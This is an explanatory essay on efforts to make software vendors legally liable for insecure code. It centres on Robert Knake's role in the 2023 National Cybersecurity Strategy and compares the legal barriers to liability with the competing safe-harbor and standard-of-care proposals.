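# Robert Knake and the Push to Make Software Vendors Liable for Insecure Code

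## Who Knake is, and why software makers rarely pay for insecure code

Robert Knake is an American cybersecurity policy specialist who led the development of the *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, which the Biden White House published in March 2023. Its most disputed proposal was on software liability, a legal duty on a software maker to pay for the harm caused by security flaws in its product. The administration pledged to work with Congress on a law that would make vendors, the companies that make and sell or license software, liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. The law would also prevent vendors with market power from using contracts to escape all responsibility, while a "safe harbor" would protect those that develop their software securely. No such law existed in late 2025, when Musser (2025) surveyed the field in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, published in the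 New York University Law Review, and found vendors close to immune from liability.

Knake had worked on federal cyber policy for years before he joined the office that wrote the strategy. He spent about a year as a senior counselor at the Department of Homeland Security, then directed cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2011 to 2015. There he built the federal processes for responding to cyber incidents and managing vulnerabilities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rob Knake*. He wrote two books, *Cyber War* and *The Fifth Domain*, with Richard Clarke, George W. Bush's former counterterrorism chief.

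In February 2022 Knake joined the White House's new Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Paladin Capital Group's *Robert Knake* describes him as its first deputy director "for Strategy and Budget". His boss, Chris Inglis, left in mid-February 2023, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, shortly before the strategy came out. Knake left four months later, while the office was still writing the plan to carry out the strategy.

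The Record's *White House cyber official Rob Knake to depart* describes Knake as a key architect of the strategy who oversaw the work day to day and settled differences among the many agencies that had a say in the text. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the outlet that Knake was one of the main reasons the strategy "turned out so well". This is good evidence that he ran the process but weaker evidence of his own opinions, because the text had to be acceptable to all those agencies. Its passage on liability may go further than he would have gone alone, or less far.

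Since leaving government, he has worked mostly in the security business. The McCrary Institute's *Rob Knake* lists him as head of strategy at ActZero, which sells managed detection and response, a service that monitors clients' networks for intruders. The Institute for Security and Technology, where he is a senior adjunct policy advisor, also lists him as a principal at the consultancy Orkestrel. He also advises Paladin, an investment firm.

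### What stands between a hacked customer and compensation

A business that loses money because hackers exploited a flaw in software it licensed can sue the vendor for breach of contract or in tort, the branch of law covering wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The usual tort claim would be negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the business must show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, that the vendor fell short of the standard of care (the level of precaution the law required), and that this failure caused the loss.

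Judges ordinarily decide as a matter of law whether a vendor had a duty to its customers, and juries decide whether it was careful enough. Without a duty, even a plainly careless vendor can owe nothing. Musser emphasizes this division because reformers have spent most of their effort on defining reasonable care, while the two rules that do most to keep customers from recovering, the enforcement of license terms and the bar on purely economic loss, both concern duty.

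The software license itself usually blocks a contract claim. Vendors include disclaimers, terms by which they refuse or cap responsibility for defects in their software. Some disclaim implied warranties, the promises of basic quality that the law would otherwise read into a sale. Others disclaim tort liability or limit the damages a customer can collect. Musser finds that courts routinely enforce these terms, even though customers mostly get them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. An enforceable waiver also cancels tort duties that the vendor would otherwise owe, so the same disclaimer can defeat both contract and tort claims.

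Being large does not seem to help a buyer much. Dempsey (2023) notes in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* that licenses disclaim liability whether the user is a consumer or an operator of critical infrastructure. The White House attributed this to vendors' market position, which lets them "fully disclaim liability by contract". Dempsey, who lectures in law at Berkeley, also said in Dark Reading's *Software Security* (2024) that contract terms had shielded companies whose vulnerable products cost customers millions. A vendor that expressly promised secure software could still face a claim for breaking that promise, but very few vendors make such a promise. Musser cites a 2008 article by the legal scholar Michael Scott, who knew of no reported decision that had unequivocally found a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

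A disclaimer binds the people who accepted the license, but bank depositors and hospital patients whose records sit in somebody else's software never accepted one. Their main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence suits over purely financial loss, meaning loss without bodily injury or property damage. Courts defend the rule partly because they worry that a moment's oversight could expose a company to unlimited claims from strangers and bankrupt even a rich one. If the parties have a contract, courts also hold that the buyer should have bargained for a remedy in advance, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *East River* (1986), a case about a product that malfunctioned. This second argument seems weak where the buyer had no chance to bargain.

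For software, the rule is close to a general immunity, since most programs do not control anything physical. They can leak or delete data or shut a computer down, but the resulting damage is financial, such as lost business, ransom payments and cleanup costs. Courts have been more receptive when code has physically hurt someone. Musser lists suits over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart, a chip that made a truck stall in an intersection, and a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died. The plaintiffs in the baby monitor case lost because they lacked adequate expert testimony, though the court accepted that better evidence could support such a claim. In another case, Intel had found a vulnerability in some of its processors, and the patch slowed them by as much as half. Buyers sued for negligence, but a federal court in California dismissed the claim because the only damage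 was to the product itself.

Each state has its own version of the rule, however. In litigation over the data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota examined the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not bar the claims on its face. A current case may test how far these differences allow claims against a software vendor. In May 2023 hackers exploited MOVEit, a file transfer program made by Progress Software, and took the personal data of many other organizations' customers. In July 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against Progress to go forward, including negligence and breach of contract, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025).

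That ruling let the claims proceed but doesn't require anyone to pay. Meanwhile, companies further down the chain have been settling. Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* records settlements of $5.25 million by Cadence Bank, $2.4 million by a family-owned bank in Nebraska, and $2.5 million by Bank of America and the accounting firm EY. The $2.5 million goes to nearly 200,000 people, or about $13 each.

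Products liability, which is liability for harm caused by a defective product, seems to let a customer avoid arguing about the vendor's conduct. The court looks mainly at the product and asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the flaw. In a negligence case, it would judge the developer's conduct by considering what it tested, what others in the trade do, and how risky the software was. But the plaintiff first has to persuade the court that software is a "product", and courts have disagreed on this. They are most likely to agree with the plaintiff when the code is tied to a physical object such as the truck. In *Lemons and Liability*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Woods (2023) quoted a quip that religion and software are the only two products exempt from product liability. The heart monitor case shows that this is an exaggeration, but it is close to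 true for software sold on its own.

Dempsey sees a precedent in the car industry. Early carmakers argued that they owed nothing to drivers because they sold to dealers, and that they were not responsible for parts made by other firms. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, rejected both arguments in a case about a faulty wheel on a Buick and held the company responsible for the finished car. The comparison works well for vendors that build other people's components into their own products. It is less helpful for recovering purely financial losses, because the Buick's owner was physically injured and so the economic loss rule did not bar his claim. Calling software a product would not by itself remove that rule, which applies to defective products too.

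Another obstacle to liability is that a vulnerability harms nobody until a hacker exploits it, and courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing. Musser collects cases in which courts refused to hold manufacturers liable for fertilizer that terrorists made into a bomb, Tylenol capsules that a poisoner had tampered with, and hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter used. Courts have made exceptions. In *Kline* (1970), a court in Washington, D.C., held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant because the landlord had known of a series of assaults in the building's common areas and had stopped employing a doorman anyway.

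Vendors resemble that landlord in that often only they can take the precaution, and their customers have entrusted them with something valuable. But the landlord's duty rested on knowledge of particular crimes already happening. The comparison therefore largely holds for a vendor that leaves a flaw open when it knows attackers are using it, but not for one whose flaw nobody has noticed yet. This barrier is probably the least settled of the four, because the license or the economic loss rule usually ends a case before a court needs to reach it.

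Public authorities can act even when customers cannot. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have penalized companies after major security failures, but these cases are sporadic and do not compensate the people who lost money.

### Why a vendor ships a flaw it could fix

To see how these rules affect a vendor's decision, suppose that shortly before release a vendor finds a flaw that would cost $2 million to fix. If the flaw stays in, the vendor expects attacks to cost its customers $10 million and lost sales to cost the vendor itself $0.5 million once word gets out.

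A vendor that considers only its own costs compares the $2 million repair with the $0.5 million the flaw would cost it, and ships the flaw. It saves $1.5 million, while its customers lose $10 million that the repair would have prevented. Economists call the customers' loss an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision. Schneier writes in *Information Security and Externalities* that companies make the same calculation in practice and find it cheaper to put up with occasional bad press and patch problems afterwards than to design security in from the start.

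The example depends on the lost sales being small. They probably often are, because buyers can seldom tell secure software from insecure software. Woods borrows the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot pick out the bad cars, known as lemons. In Woods's illustration, a carefully built program costs $200,000 to make and a careless one $100,000. If customers cannot see the difference, they will not pay extra for the careful one, and the vendor that spent more is at a disadvantage.

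If the vendor is liable for all of its customers' losses, shipping the flaw costs it $10.5 million and fixing it costs $2 million, so it makes the fix. Schneier argues more generally in *Liabilities and Software Vulnerabilities* that once users can sue, manufacturers pay the true economic cost of poor software "and not just a piece of it".

The vendor can have reason to fix the flaw even if it expects to pay only part of its customers' losses. If it expects to pay a share *s* of them, shipping the flaw costs it 0.5 + 10*s* million dollars, while fixing it costs $2 million. The two are equal when *s* is 0.15, so the repair is worthwhile if the vendor expects to pay more than 15 percent. This low threshold matters because liability in practice does not cover all losses. Some victims never find out how the hackers got in, some do not sue, and some settle cheaply. The vendor may well pass the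 $2 million on in its prices, but customers would still be far better off than if they had borne the $10 million in losses.

Even with liability, some repairs would not be worth making. If the fix cost $12 million, the vendor would lose less by shipping the code unfixed and paying the $10.5 million, and the fix would be a poor use of money anyway, since it would prevent only $10 million of harm. Under negligence, the vendor might owe nothing for skipping it, because a court could well find that reasonable care did not require so expensive a precaution. The vendor would have a much harder time defending a decision to skip the $2 million repair.

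These figures also assume an unusually easy case, in which the vendor knows about the flaw and can estimate the cost of both the repair and the damage. Musser cites research that found the median vulnerability goes undiscovered for years. A vendor can't estimate the cost of repairing a flaw it hasn't found. Before release, it can only decide how hard to look, and a court would later have to decide whether it had looked hard enough.

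## Knake's case for vendor responsibility and the 2023 strategy

Knake wrote little about vendor liability before the 2023 strategy came out. Most of his proposals concern companies that run networks or hold data, which are usually software vendors' customers. The clearest exception is a passage of his 2019 testimony, in which he asked Congress to make manufacturers of internet-connected devices pay for the harm their products cause.

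### Knake's own proposals

In *Cyber War* (2010), Knake and Clarke concluded that private companies could not defend themselves against determined attackers. They proposed a "Defensive Triad": the largest internet providers would scan their traffic for malware, power companies would separate the grid from the public internet, and the Defense Department would secure its own networks. In *Book Review*, Schneier disagreed with them about the methods but agreed that regulation was needed. He did not expect the market to secure the big providers and the grid, because they are worth far more to the country than to their owners. He makes much the same argument about insecure software, but in this case the rules would apply to the companies operating the networks.

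When Knake and Clarke published *The Fifth Domain* in 2019, they were more hopeful about operators. They found that some companies were holding off even state hackers by patching consistently, dividing up their networks and watching for threats. Thompson writes in a review of the same name that they wanted companies to lead their own defense and the government to "nudge" them and share information. But they also supported an overhaul of regulation, and gave examples of targeted rules that had encouraged innovation.

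Knake (2019) turned to manufacturers that October in *Preparing for the Future*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee. He described a market in connected devices with poor code, firmware that is hard to update, and owners who set a device up and forget about it. He supported a bill to set security standards for devices the federal government buys, since a company that builds one version for all its customers would probably meet those standards in every sale. But he thought requirements alone were not enough. He wanted device makers to be responsible for security over a product's whole life, by "making them liable for harm caused by their devices". He admitted that this was "a radical departure" for information technology, but argued that it was justified because such devices were spreading into national security and life-safety systems.

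Knake's proposal for life-safety devices is narrower than what the White House proposed in 2023. He did not ask for liability for ordinary business software, such as the file transfer program in the MOVEit case. A life-safety device that fails may injure someone, and courts are already most open to claims for that kind of harm. But his wording is stricter than the strategy's in one respect. Taken literally, it would make manufacturers liable for any harm their devices cause, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, though he may not have meant it that way.

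In the same testimony, Knake made a second liability proposal, developed with Stephen Flynn, his director at Northeastern University's Global Resilience Institute. It would make the holders of data pay rather than the vendors. It was modeled on the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Under that law, the owner of a ship entering US waters must show that they or their insurer can cover the cost of cleaning up a spill. Knake wanted Congress to put a price on each personal record and require anyone holding such records to insure against losing them. He suggested about $1,000 per record, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript of the hearing. A company with 140 million records, the number he used, would need about $140 billion of cover.

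Knake conceded that insurers could not yet measure security well enough to price such policies, but he was confident that they would learn. The pressure on vendors would be only indirect, because an insurer might charge a company more for running badly made software, and the company might then look for a better product. If a vendor's carelessness caused a breach, its disclaimer would usually stop the insurer from recovering what it had paid out.

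Knake became more willing to compel companies to act. About two years earlier, he had told the same subcommittee that he did not recommend forcing companies to report breaches to the government, because it would make the relationship adversarial. He preferred that insurers require disclosure in their policies. By October 2019 he was arguing that markets alone would not solve the problem and that careful regulation was necessary, though his proposals still put most of the burden on operators and data holders. It is unclear whether he had come to favor general vendor liability by 2023 or was carrying out a policy that others in the administration wanted.

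### What the White House asked Congress to do

The liability passage of the 2023 strategy, Strategic Objective 3.3, covers software products and services in general. Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy* quotes the administration's complaint that "too many vendors ignore best practices for secure development". But the administration accepted that even the best development programs cannot prevent every vulnerability, so a customer could not win merely by showing that a flaw existed. The test is whether the vendor took reasonable precautions, which is close to ordinary negligence.

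A White House strategy cannot create a right to sue, so the details would depend on Congress. The proposed limit would stop vendors with market power from fully disclaiming liability, but it seems that a dominant vendor could still cap its damages and a small vendor could still disclaim everything. The White House did not define market power. A company can have customers who cannot easily do without it even if it is modest in size, such as the maker of a specialized file transfer program.

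The law would also set higher standards of care for software in certain high-risk uses, though the strategy does not list those uses. The administration planned to base the safe harbor on existing guidance such as the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to update the safe harbor as tools improved.

The strategy's safe harbor is in tension with what Knake told the House in 2019. He said that the government should require outcomes, because adversaries would get around any fixed requirements, and that the goal should not be "to meet a list of Government requirements". A safe harbor based on recommended practices rewards vendors for following a list. Knake may have changed his mind, or the agencies whose differences he was settling may have preferred something more predictable.

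Commercial products commonly include open-source components that volunteers wrote and gave away for anyone to use and modify. The strategy passages quoted in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, a 2023 debate, place responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, not on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product. The company selling the finished product would be liable for the component, much as Buick was liable for a wheel that another firm had made. Suing the volunteers would rarely work anyway. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) attributes their long freedom from tort liability partly to license terms and partly to the nature of the work, which is free, noncommercial, scattered among many people and often anonymous. The strategy's approach gives vendors a reason to check the open-source code they use, but it leaves a gap where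 a customer installs open-source software directly and no company has sold it.

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress had set up to rethink cyber policy, had already recommended liability for "final goods assemblers". These are the companies that license a product to its user and are most responsible for putting it on the market. They would pay for damage from attacks on known vulnerabilities that they had failed to patch. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reports that roughly 80 percent of the commission's 82 recommendations had taken effect by the fall of 2024, but the liability proposal had not.

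The Solarium rule would be easier for a court to apply, because a judge could compare the date the vendor learned of a flaw with the date it released a patch, without having to decide what good software development looks like. But Dempsey told The Record that vendors should also answer for flaws nobody has found yet, if reasonable coding would have avoided them. Under a rule limited to known flaws, a vendor that searches its code thoroughly would have more flaws to patch on time, and so more exposure to liability, than one that barely looks. The strategy's "reasonable precautions" standard would also cover the vendor that barely looks, but somebody would have to define the standard of care.

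### The argument for liability and the objections to it

The case for the 2023 proposal rests on four premises: buyers cannot judge how secure software is, vendors do not bear most of the losses when it fails, vendors could prevent those losses more cheaply than anyone else, and voluntary measures have not led them to do so.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that surveyed the debate in 2024, describes the first of these as a common reason for thinking the market is broken. Software companies disagree, telling The Record that businesses already answer to their customers, invest in security to protect their reputations, and can negotiate over security in their contracts. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council replied that some sellers of virtual private networks, which companies use for remote access, were obvious counterexamples. Other experts said few customers have the leverage to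 negotiate with a large software company or know enough to make demands.

The Record also reports that even major incidents rarely have lasting effects on what customers choose, citing the worldwide outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. This is stronger evidence against the industry's position, because everybody knew about that failure. It also suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem, since customers may know that a product is bad and keep it because switching would cost too much. Better information would help uninformed buyers but do little for customers who can't afford to switch, whereas liability could help both.

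License terms and the economic loss rule leave most losses from insecure software with customers and the people whose data they hold. The industry's main reply is that moving these losses to vendors would do more harm than good. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, said that companies thinking about liability would have less time for "higher-value activities". Brandon Pugh, in the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, worries that the facts of a breach are often unclear and that a badly designed law could let opportunists sue careful and careless companies alike for money.

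Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, answered the industry by pointing to cars, which the government regulates and which have not been "litigated out of existence". Her example shows that an industry can survive liability, but not that liability is cheap. Liability is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. In the earlier example, a $2 million repair saved customers $10 million, so legal fees, insurance and delayed products could cost up to another $8 million before the rule did more harm than good. Young and Sharma give no such figures, and the balance probably differs a good deal between a large vendor and a start-up that cannot afford a lawyer.

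The third premise makes the vendor the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. NYU's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* (2023) treats this as the reasoning behind the White House proposal, which would put the cost of flaws on the party best placed to avoid them. Suppose the vendor in the example has 10,000 customers, and testing and installing a patch costs each of them $500. Together they would spend $5 million on a flaw the vendor could have removed for $2 million before release.

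Once the vendor has released a patch, though, each customer can spend $500 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, and nobody else can install the patch for it. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, an older series on software liability, notes that many users patch late or not at all. If the vendor had to cover every loss, those users would have even less reason to patch promptly. A law could address this by reducing the damages a customer recovers if it ignored an available patch for an unreasonable time, as courts already do when an injured person has been careless.

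The objection is also weaker where the vendor has made patching difficult. In his testimony about connected devices, Knake blamed manufacturers for firmware that is hard to update and for devices that never receive updates. An owner cannot be the least-cost avoider if there is no patch to install. A vendor can also influence how many customers patch, for instance by making updates automatic, so some of the losses on unpatched systems are within its control.

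Opponents of liability also say that insecure software is not the biggest problem, because many attacks start with phishing, in which a hacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Fixing a vendor's code will not stop an employee from handing over a password, which limits how much liability can achieve, but this does not excuse flaws vendors could have prevented.

Knake's 2019 testimony supports the last premise, on voluntary measures. He said that for most of the previous twenty years, governments of both parties had tried to get out of the way and let markets solve the problem. In his view, the industries managing cyber risk best were finance and defense contracting, both of which the government regulates. This suggests that regulation helps, but it may not be the main cause. Banks also have a lot to lose and a lot of money to spend. Thompson reports that JPMorgan and other major banks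 each spend more than $500 million a year protecting their systems. The rules in these industries also apply mostly to companies that use software, so the industries' success is weak evidence of how vendors would respond to lawsuits.

Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, accepts that vendors are better placed than users to improve security but thinks tort liability is the wrong way to make them do it. He would have vendors show how they develop their software, building on Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order that used federal purchasing to promote secure development. This resembles the device bill Knake supported in 2019. Knake expected purchasing rules to help but thought them insufficient without liability. Lipner's approach would cost less to try, but a vendor that sells little to the government would have less reason to comply.

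Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* raises a different worry, that liability would let the government dictate how people write code. Under ordinary negligence law, vendors choose their own methods and courts judge those methods only afterwards. The worry applies more to the safe harbor, because if following a government-approved list is the surest way to avoid a lawsuit, vendors will follow it even when they have a better method. Judging vendors by outcomes, as Knake suggested in 2019, would leave them free to choose their methods but less certain about what the law required, and any law that covers both careful and careless companies has to trade some of that freedom for certainty or the reverse.

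### What became of the proposal

NYU's account describes the software trade groups' first reaction as surprisingly muted, perhaps because they expected some form of liability. They had time to organize, because the new national cyber director, Harry Coker, did not tell an audience of technology executives until early 2024 that his office was working with academics and legal experts on different "liability regimes", according to The Record's *Coker*. On March 27, ONCD brought law professors and think tank experts to the White House for a symposium on the subject (ONCD, 2024). Sharma, who attended, called it a good first step but said it left many important questions largely untouched. A few weeks later, BSA hosted officials from the office and gave them the industry's views.

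In August, *National Cyber Director Coker teases upcoming software liability proposal* (Mitchell, 2024) quoted Coker as saying, "We are developing a software liability proposal." That fall, his office had still not settled the proposal's basic design. Nick Leiserson, one of the office's assistant directors, told The Record that legal experts had urged it to rely on tort suits, while officials were considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting the standard of care. He said all options were still being considered.

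Leiserson expected the office to finish gathering views by the end of March 2025, more than two months after the presidential term ended. The subject is hard, and Dempsey had said that everyone involved expected it to take years. Herr put more of the blame on the administration, which he thought too willing to defer to industry. Sharma feared that the companies would shape the rules meant for them. By January 2025, Congress had passed no liability law. The Aerospace Corporation's *WH National Cyber Director Finalizing Software Liability Proposals* reports that Coker was still presenting liability that month as work for the next administration.

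The new Trump administration had promised to repeal much of the previous four years' regulation. An article in Lawfare argued that it should still keep working on software security, because leaving critical infrastructure vulnerable would be a mistake whatever one thought of regulation. The administration's national cyber strategy, published in March 2026, promises to cut the regulatory burden but doesn't identify which rules are burdensome. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, James Lewis, who had praised Knake's work on the 2023 strategy, calls this move away from regulation a major shift from that document. Lewis adds that the Biden administration emphasized market failure but had barely begun to act on it by 2024.

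Pressure may still come from abroad. Some experts who spoke to The Record thought that strict European rules could lead American vendors to ask Congress for milder rules. The European Union has since adopted initial rules on software security and product liability, but SWP's *Cybersecurity Needs Secure Software* (2026), a German policy paper, identifies gaps in them and casts doubt on whether all member states will enforce them strictly. If enforcement is weak, American vendors would have little reason to ask Congress for rules.

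## How a safe harbor would work, and what legal scholars dispute

A safe harbor shields a vendor from liability if it meets set conditions. In an ordinary negligence case, the customer must prove that the vendor was careless, and the vendor learns what counted as reasonable care only when the court rules. Under a safe harbor, the vendor must prove that it met the conditions, usually with records of how it built and tested the product, but it knows in advance what those records must show. A vendor that fails to meet the conditions doesn't automatically lose, but it must defend itself under the standard of care. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) point out in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* that the 2023 strategy relies on both a standard of care and a safe harbor.

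A safe harbor gives the vendor certainty, but some customers will lose money to a real flaw and recover nothing. Suppose a vendor expects to pay $5 million in claims over a product's life. If the safe harbor requires $3 million of testing that prevents $8 million of customers' losses, the vendor saves $2 million. Customers gain $3 million, since they give up $5 million in compensation but avoid $8 million in losses. But if the safe harbor requires only $200,000 of paperwork that prevents nothing, the vendor saves $4.8 million and customers lose $5 million in compensation. Much of the argument among scholars is about whether anyone can write conditions that require real testing and that a court could apply.

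### Leiserson's two options and the role of the SSDF

ONCD had not chosen a design when the strategy came out. Later that month, Nick Leiserson described two options at an event hosted by BSA (Friedman, 2023, *National Cyber Director office opens discussion on liability, role of safe harbor*). Under the first, NIST and industry would write secure development practices, and a vendor that could demonstrate it used them would avoid liability. Under the second, taken from the Solarium Commission, a vendor that knew about a bug and shipped the product anyway could not disclaim liability if somebody exploited the bug. Leiserson thought the people closest to the code should decide whether a bug was worth fixing, but that a vendor choosing to ship it should "have some skin in the game".

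Congress could adopt both, since the safe harbor protects careful vendors and the known-flaw rule exposes reckless ones to liability. But it would still need a standard of care for vendors that barely look for flaws.

The SSDF, the strategy's suggested basis for the shield, is guidance and is not binding by itself. NIST published the current version in February 2022. Executive Order 14028 gave it some legal weight by having companies that sell software to the government attest that they follow its practices. A false attestation could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, but the order gave private customers no right to sue. A safe harbor based on the SSDF would use it to decide whether a customer's lawsuit fails, a purpose NIST did not design it for.

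In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, a podcast interview, Pell and Dempsey (2024) discuss why the SSDF might work badly as a safe harbor standard. It calls for developers to follow secure coding practices "appropriate" to their language and environment and to configure their tools, but lets them decide which practices are appropriate and which configuration to use. A vendor could therefore rate its risks as low, choose light precautions to match, document everything, and comply in full while shipping an insecure product.

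Lipner replies that such guidance has to be general. Dempsey praises a more detailed, 168-page guide that Microsoft published in 2011. Among other things, it lists 32 memory errors that developers must fix if Visual Studio 2008 reports them in C or C++ code. Microsoft has long since replaced Visual Studio 2008, and the list was never much use to companies that used other tools or languages. Lipner, who now runs the industry nonprofit SAFECode, created the Microsoft program behind the guide, so he knows its limits well.

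Both seem to be right, which is a problem for the safe harbor. A court can't apply the SSDF without deciding what was appropriate for a given vendor, and no agency could keep an answer up to date for every combination of programming language and tool. The law might instead name a few techniques and leave the settings to vendors. Dempsey notes that the SSDF already includes some specific techniques, such as fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks. But even a short list would need exceptions. Lipner points out that fuzz testing for memory errors is almost certainly unnecessary for a product written entirely in a language that prevents them.

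### Dempsey's design

In *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), Dempsey tries to avoid the problem by making liability depend less on the developer's process. Lipner thought the proposal was a leading candidate for the administration's plan. It has three parts, which a court would consider in roughly this order.

1. **The floor.** The court asks whether the flaw belongs to a list of well-known coding mistakes. If it does, and the flaw caused the harm, the vendor pays, however careful its process was.
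2. **The shield.** If the flaw is not on the list and was hard to detect, the vendor can escape liability by showing that it followed a set of robust development practices.
3. **The defect test.** If the shield does not apply, the court asks the products liability question: could the vendor have adopted a reasonable alternative design without much extra cost?

Dempsey would base the floor on a catalog kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. In early 2024 the catalog listed 934 "weaknesses", general types of mistake that have produced hundreds of thousands of individual vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already tracks the flaws attackers exploit most, would choose perhaps a few dozen of these weaknesses after public comment. Dempsey's examples include default passwords, path traversal (tricking a program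 into opening files outside the folder it should use) and buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into other parts of a program's memory. He argues that the list would not soon be out of date, because close to half of the most dangerous weaknesses have appeared in every annual ranking since 2019.

The practices a vendor would have to follow to qualify for the safe harbor do not yet exist in a form Knake would accept. Industry could help write them, but a government agency would have the final say, much as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews security standards that the electric power industry drafts for itself.

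Dempsey limits the scheme to flaws that somebody has exploited and that have caused actual damage. Some members of an informal group of lawyers and computer scientists he helped coordinate wanted liability for every flaw. He feared this would encourage people to comb through software looking for grounds to sue, as so-called patent trolls do with patents.

The floor has drawn the sharpest technical criticism. Jeff Williams, a security specialist who helped create another well-known list of software flaws, objected that every type of vulnerability ranges from "completely obvious to insanely complex", as Resilient Cyber's *Software* reports. It would be hard to blame a developer for a complex one. Lipner makes a similar point about memory errors, the category that includes buffer overflows. Memory errors account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in major products, thirty years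 after the industry became widely aware of them. The best detection tools still miss some and raise many false alarms. Newer programming languages rule these errors out, but converting tens of millions of lines of code takes years.

Dempsey could still keep memory errors in the floor. Vendors would then pay for some flaws they could not reasonably have found, and would have a strong reason to move to safer languages. But that would come much closer to making vendors insure their products than he says he wants. Alternatively, he could limit the floor to choices a vendor can always avoid, such as unchangeable default passwords or software that nobody can update. Lipner accepts that such a floor might be workable, but says that software just meeting it could still be "woefully vulnerable". This is a good argument against relying on a floor alone, but a weaker one against Dempsey's proposal,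 which includes a defect test to catch everything the floor misses.

In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier supports the plan and thinks courts can handle the flaws in the middle, because they already divide responsibility in car crashes and restaurant poisonings. He wants vendors to share the losses, which now fall entirely on the owner of the hacked network. Lipner expects that courts would be overwhelmed. He thinks plaintiffs would argue after any attack that the flaw itself proved the vendor had failed to qualify for the safe harbor, and that lawyers and defensive paperwork would take money vendors could have spent on security.

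A certificate issued in advance could stop many such suits. Musser cites the scholar Charlotte Tschider, who has proposed a certification process. Lipner doubts that enough qualified people would do the certifying, since the engineers who can judge a development process usually prefer to build one. The US government gave up a 2004 attempt at such a scheme partly for this reason.

### What the other designs would change

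Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, law professors at Fordham, would rely more heavily on products liability. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) gives their main reasons for preferring it to negligence: it would encourage better security, handle complex legal issues, and narrow the gap between what the industry and the courts know. Congress would declare software a product and make liability waivers unenforceable. Courts would not need to reconstruct from old emails and chat messages who approved a design or why.

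Dempsey calls this a good insight and borrows it for his own defect test, but he does not want the whole system to depend on the word "reasonable". A jury typically reports only whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the defendant owes, so the next vendor learns little from the verdict. He points out that car safety developed case by case for decades before federal standards arrived, and he thinks software security is too urgent to wait that long. But his own design leaves flaws between the floor and the shield to the same kind of jury. Its advantage over Sharma and Zipursky's approach therefore depends on how many cases the floor and the shield would settle, which nobody can know until both are written.

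Under Lipner's alternative to lawsuits, vendors would attest that they follow the SSDF, and the government would audit those whose products showed a suspicious pattern of flaws. Every vendor would also publish a detailed description of its development process. Customers and consumer organizations could use these descriptions to compare vendors, and independent researchers could check them against the flaws they found. Auditing a few vendors is more practical than certifying all of them, but the plan would not compensate customers who are hacked.

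The plan also depends on who is in the White House. Musser notes that in June 2025 the Trump administration revoked much of an order, issued late in Biden's term, that had put more extensive security requirements on contractors, and criticized it for favoring "compliance checklists". The practice of publishing process descriptions might survive such changes better if buyers came to expect them, though a hospital without security engineers would struggle to judge whether a well-written description reflected a good process.

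In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) argues that the debate has focused on the wrong danger. A safe harbor makes liability more predictable, but it doesn't limit how much a vendor outside it could owe. Musser explains that this amount could be enormous because every customer runs the same code, so one flaw can hurt all of them at once. Financial losses then spread to people who have never dealt with the vendor. And because a few companies dominate many software markets, bankrupting one could leave its customers less secure than before.

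A cap on damages is difficult to design. The Solarium Commission's draft law capped liability at 15 percent of the vendor's annual revenue but did not make clear whether the cap applied to each plaintiff or to all of them together. A flaw in software from a vendor with $200 million in revenue might cost 100 customers $10 million each. If the $30 million cap applied to each plaintiff, it would not protect the vendor, because no single claim would reach it and the total would still be $1 billion. If it applied to all plaintiffs together, the first three customers to win judgments would exhaust it and leave nothing for the other 97, so every customer would have reason to sue as fast as possible.

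Musser would let the vendor convert the lawsuits into a single class action that nobody can leave, with a limited fund that the court divides among all the victims. With a $30 million fund, each of the 100 customers would get $300,000, only 3 percent of its loss, but the vendor would survive and slow plaintiffs would get the same as quick ones. Musser suggests setting the fund as a share of annual profits, but a company that makes a loss would then owe nothing, so revenue would be a safer measure.

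In the law review article, Musser would also restrict who can sue. Vendors would owe a duty only to people with whom they have a contractual or nearly contractual relationship, and courts would judge developers by professional standards, as they judge lawyers and doctors in malpractice cases. The restriction would keep strangers from suing, but it would also leave bank depositors and hospital patients whose data was stolen without a claim against the vendor.

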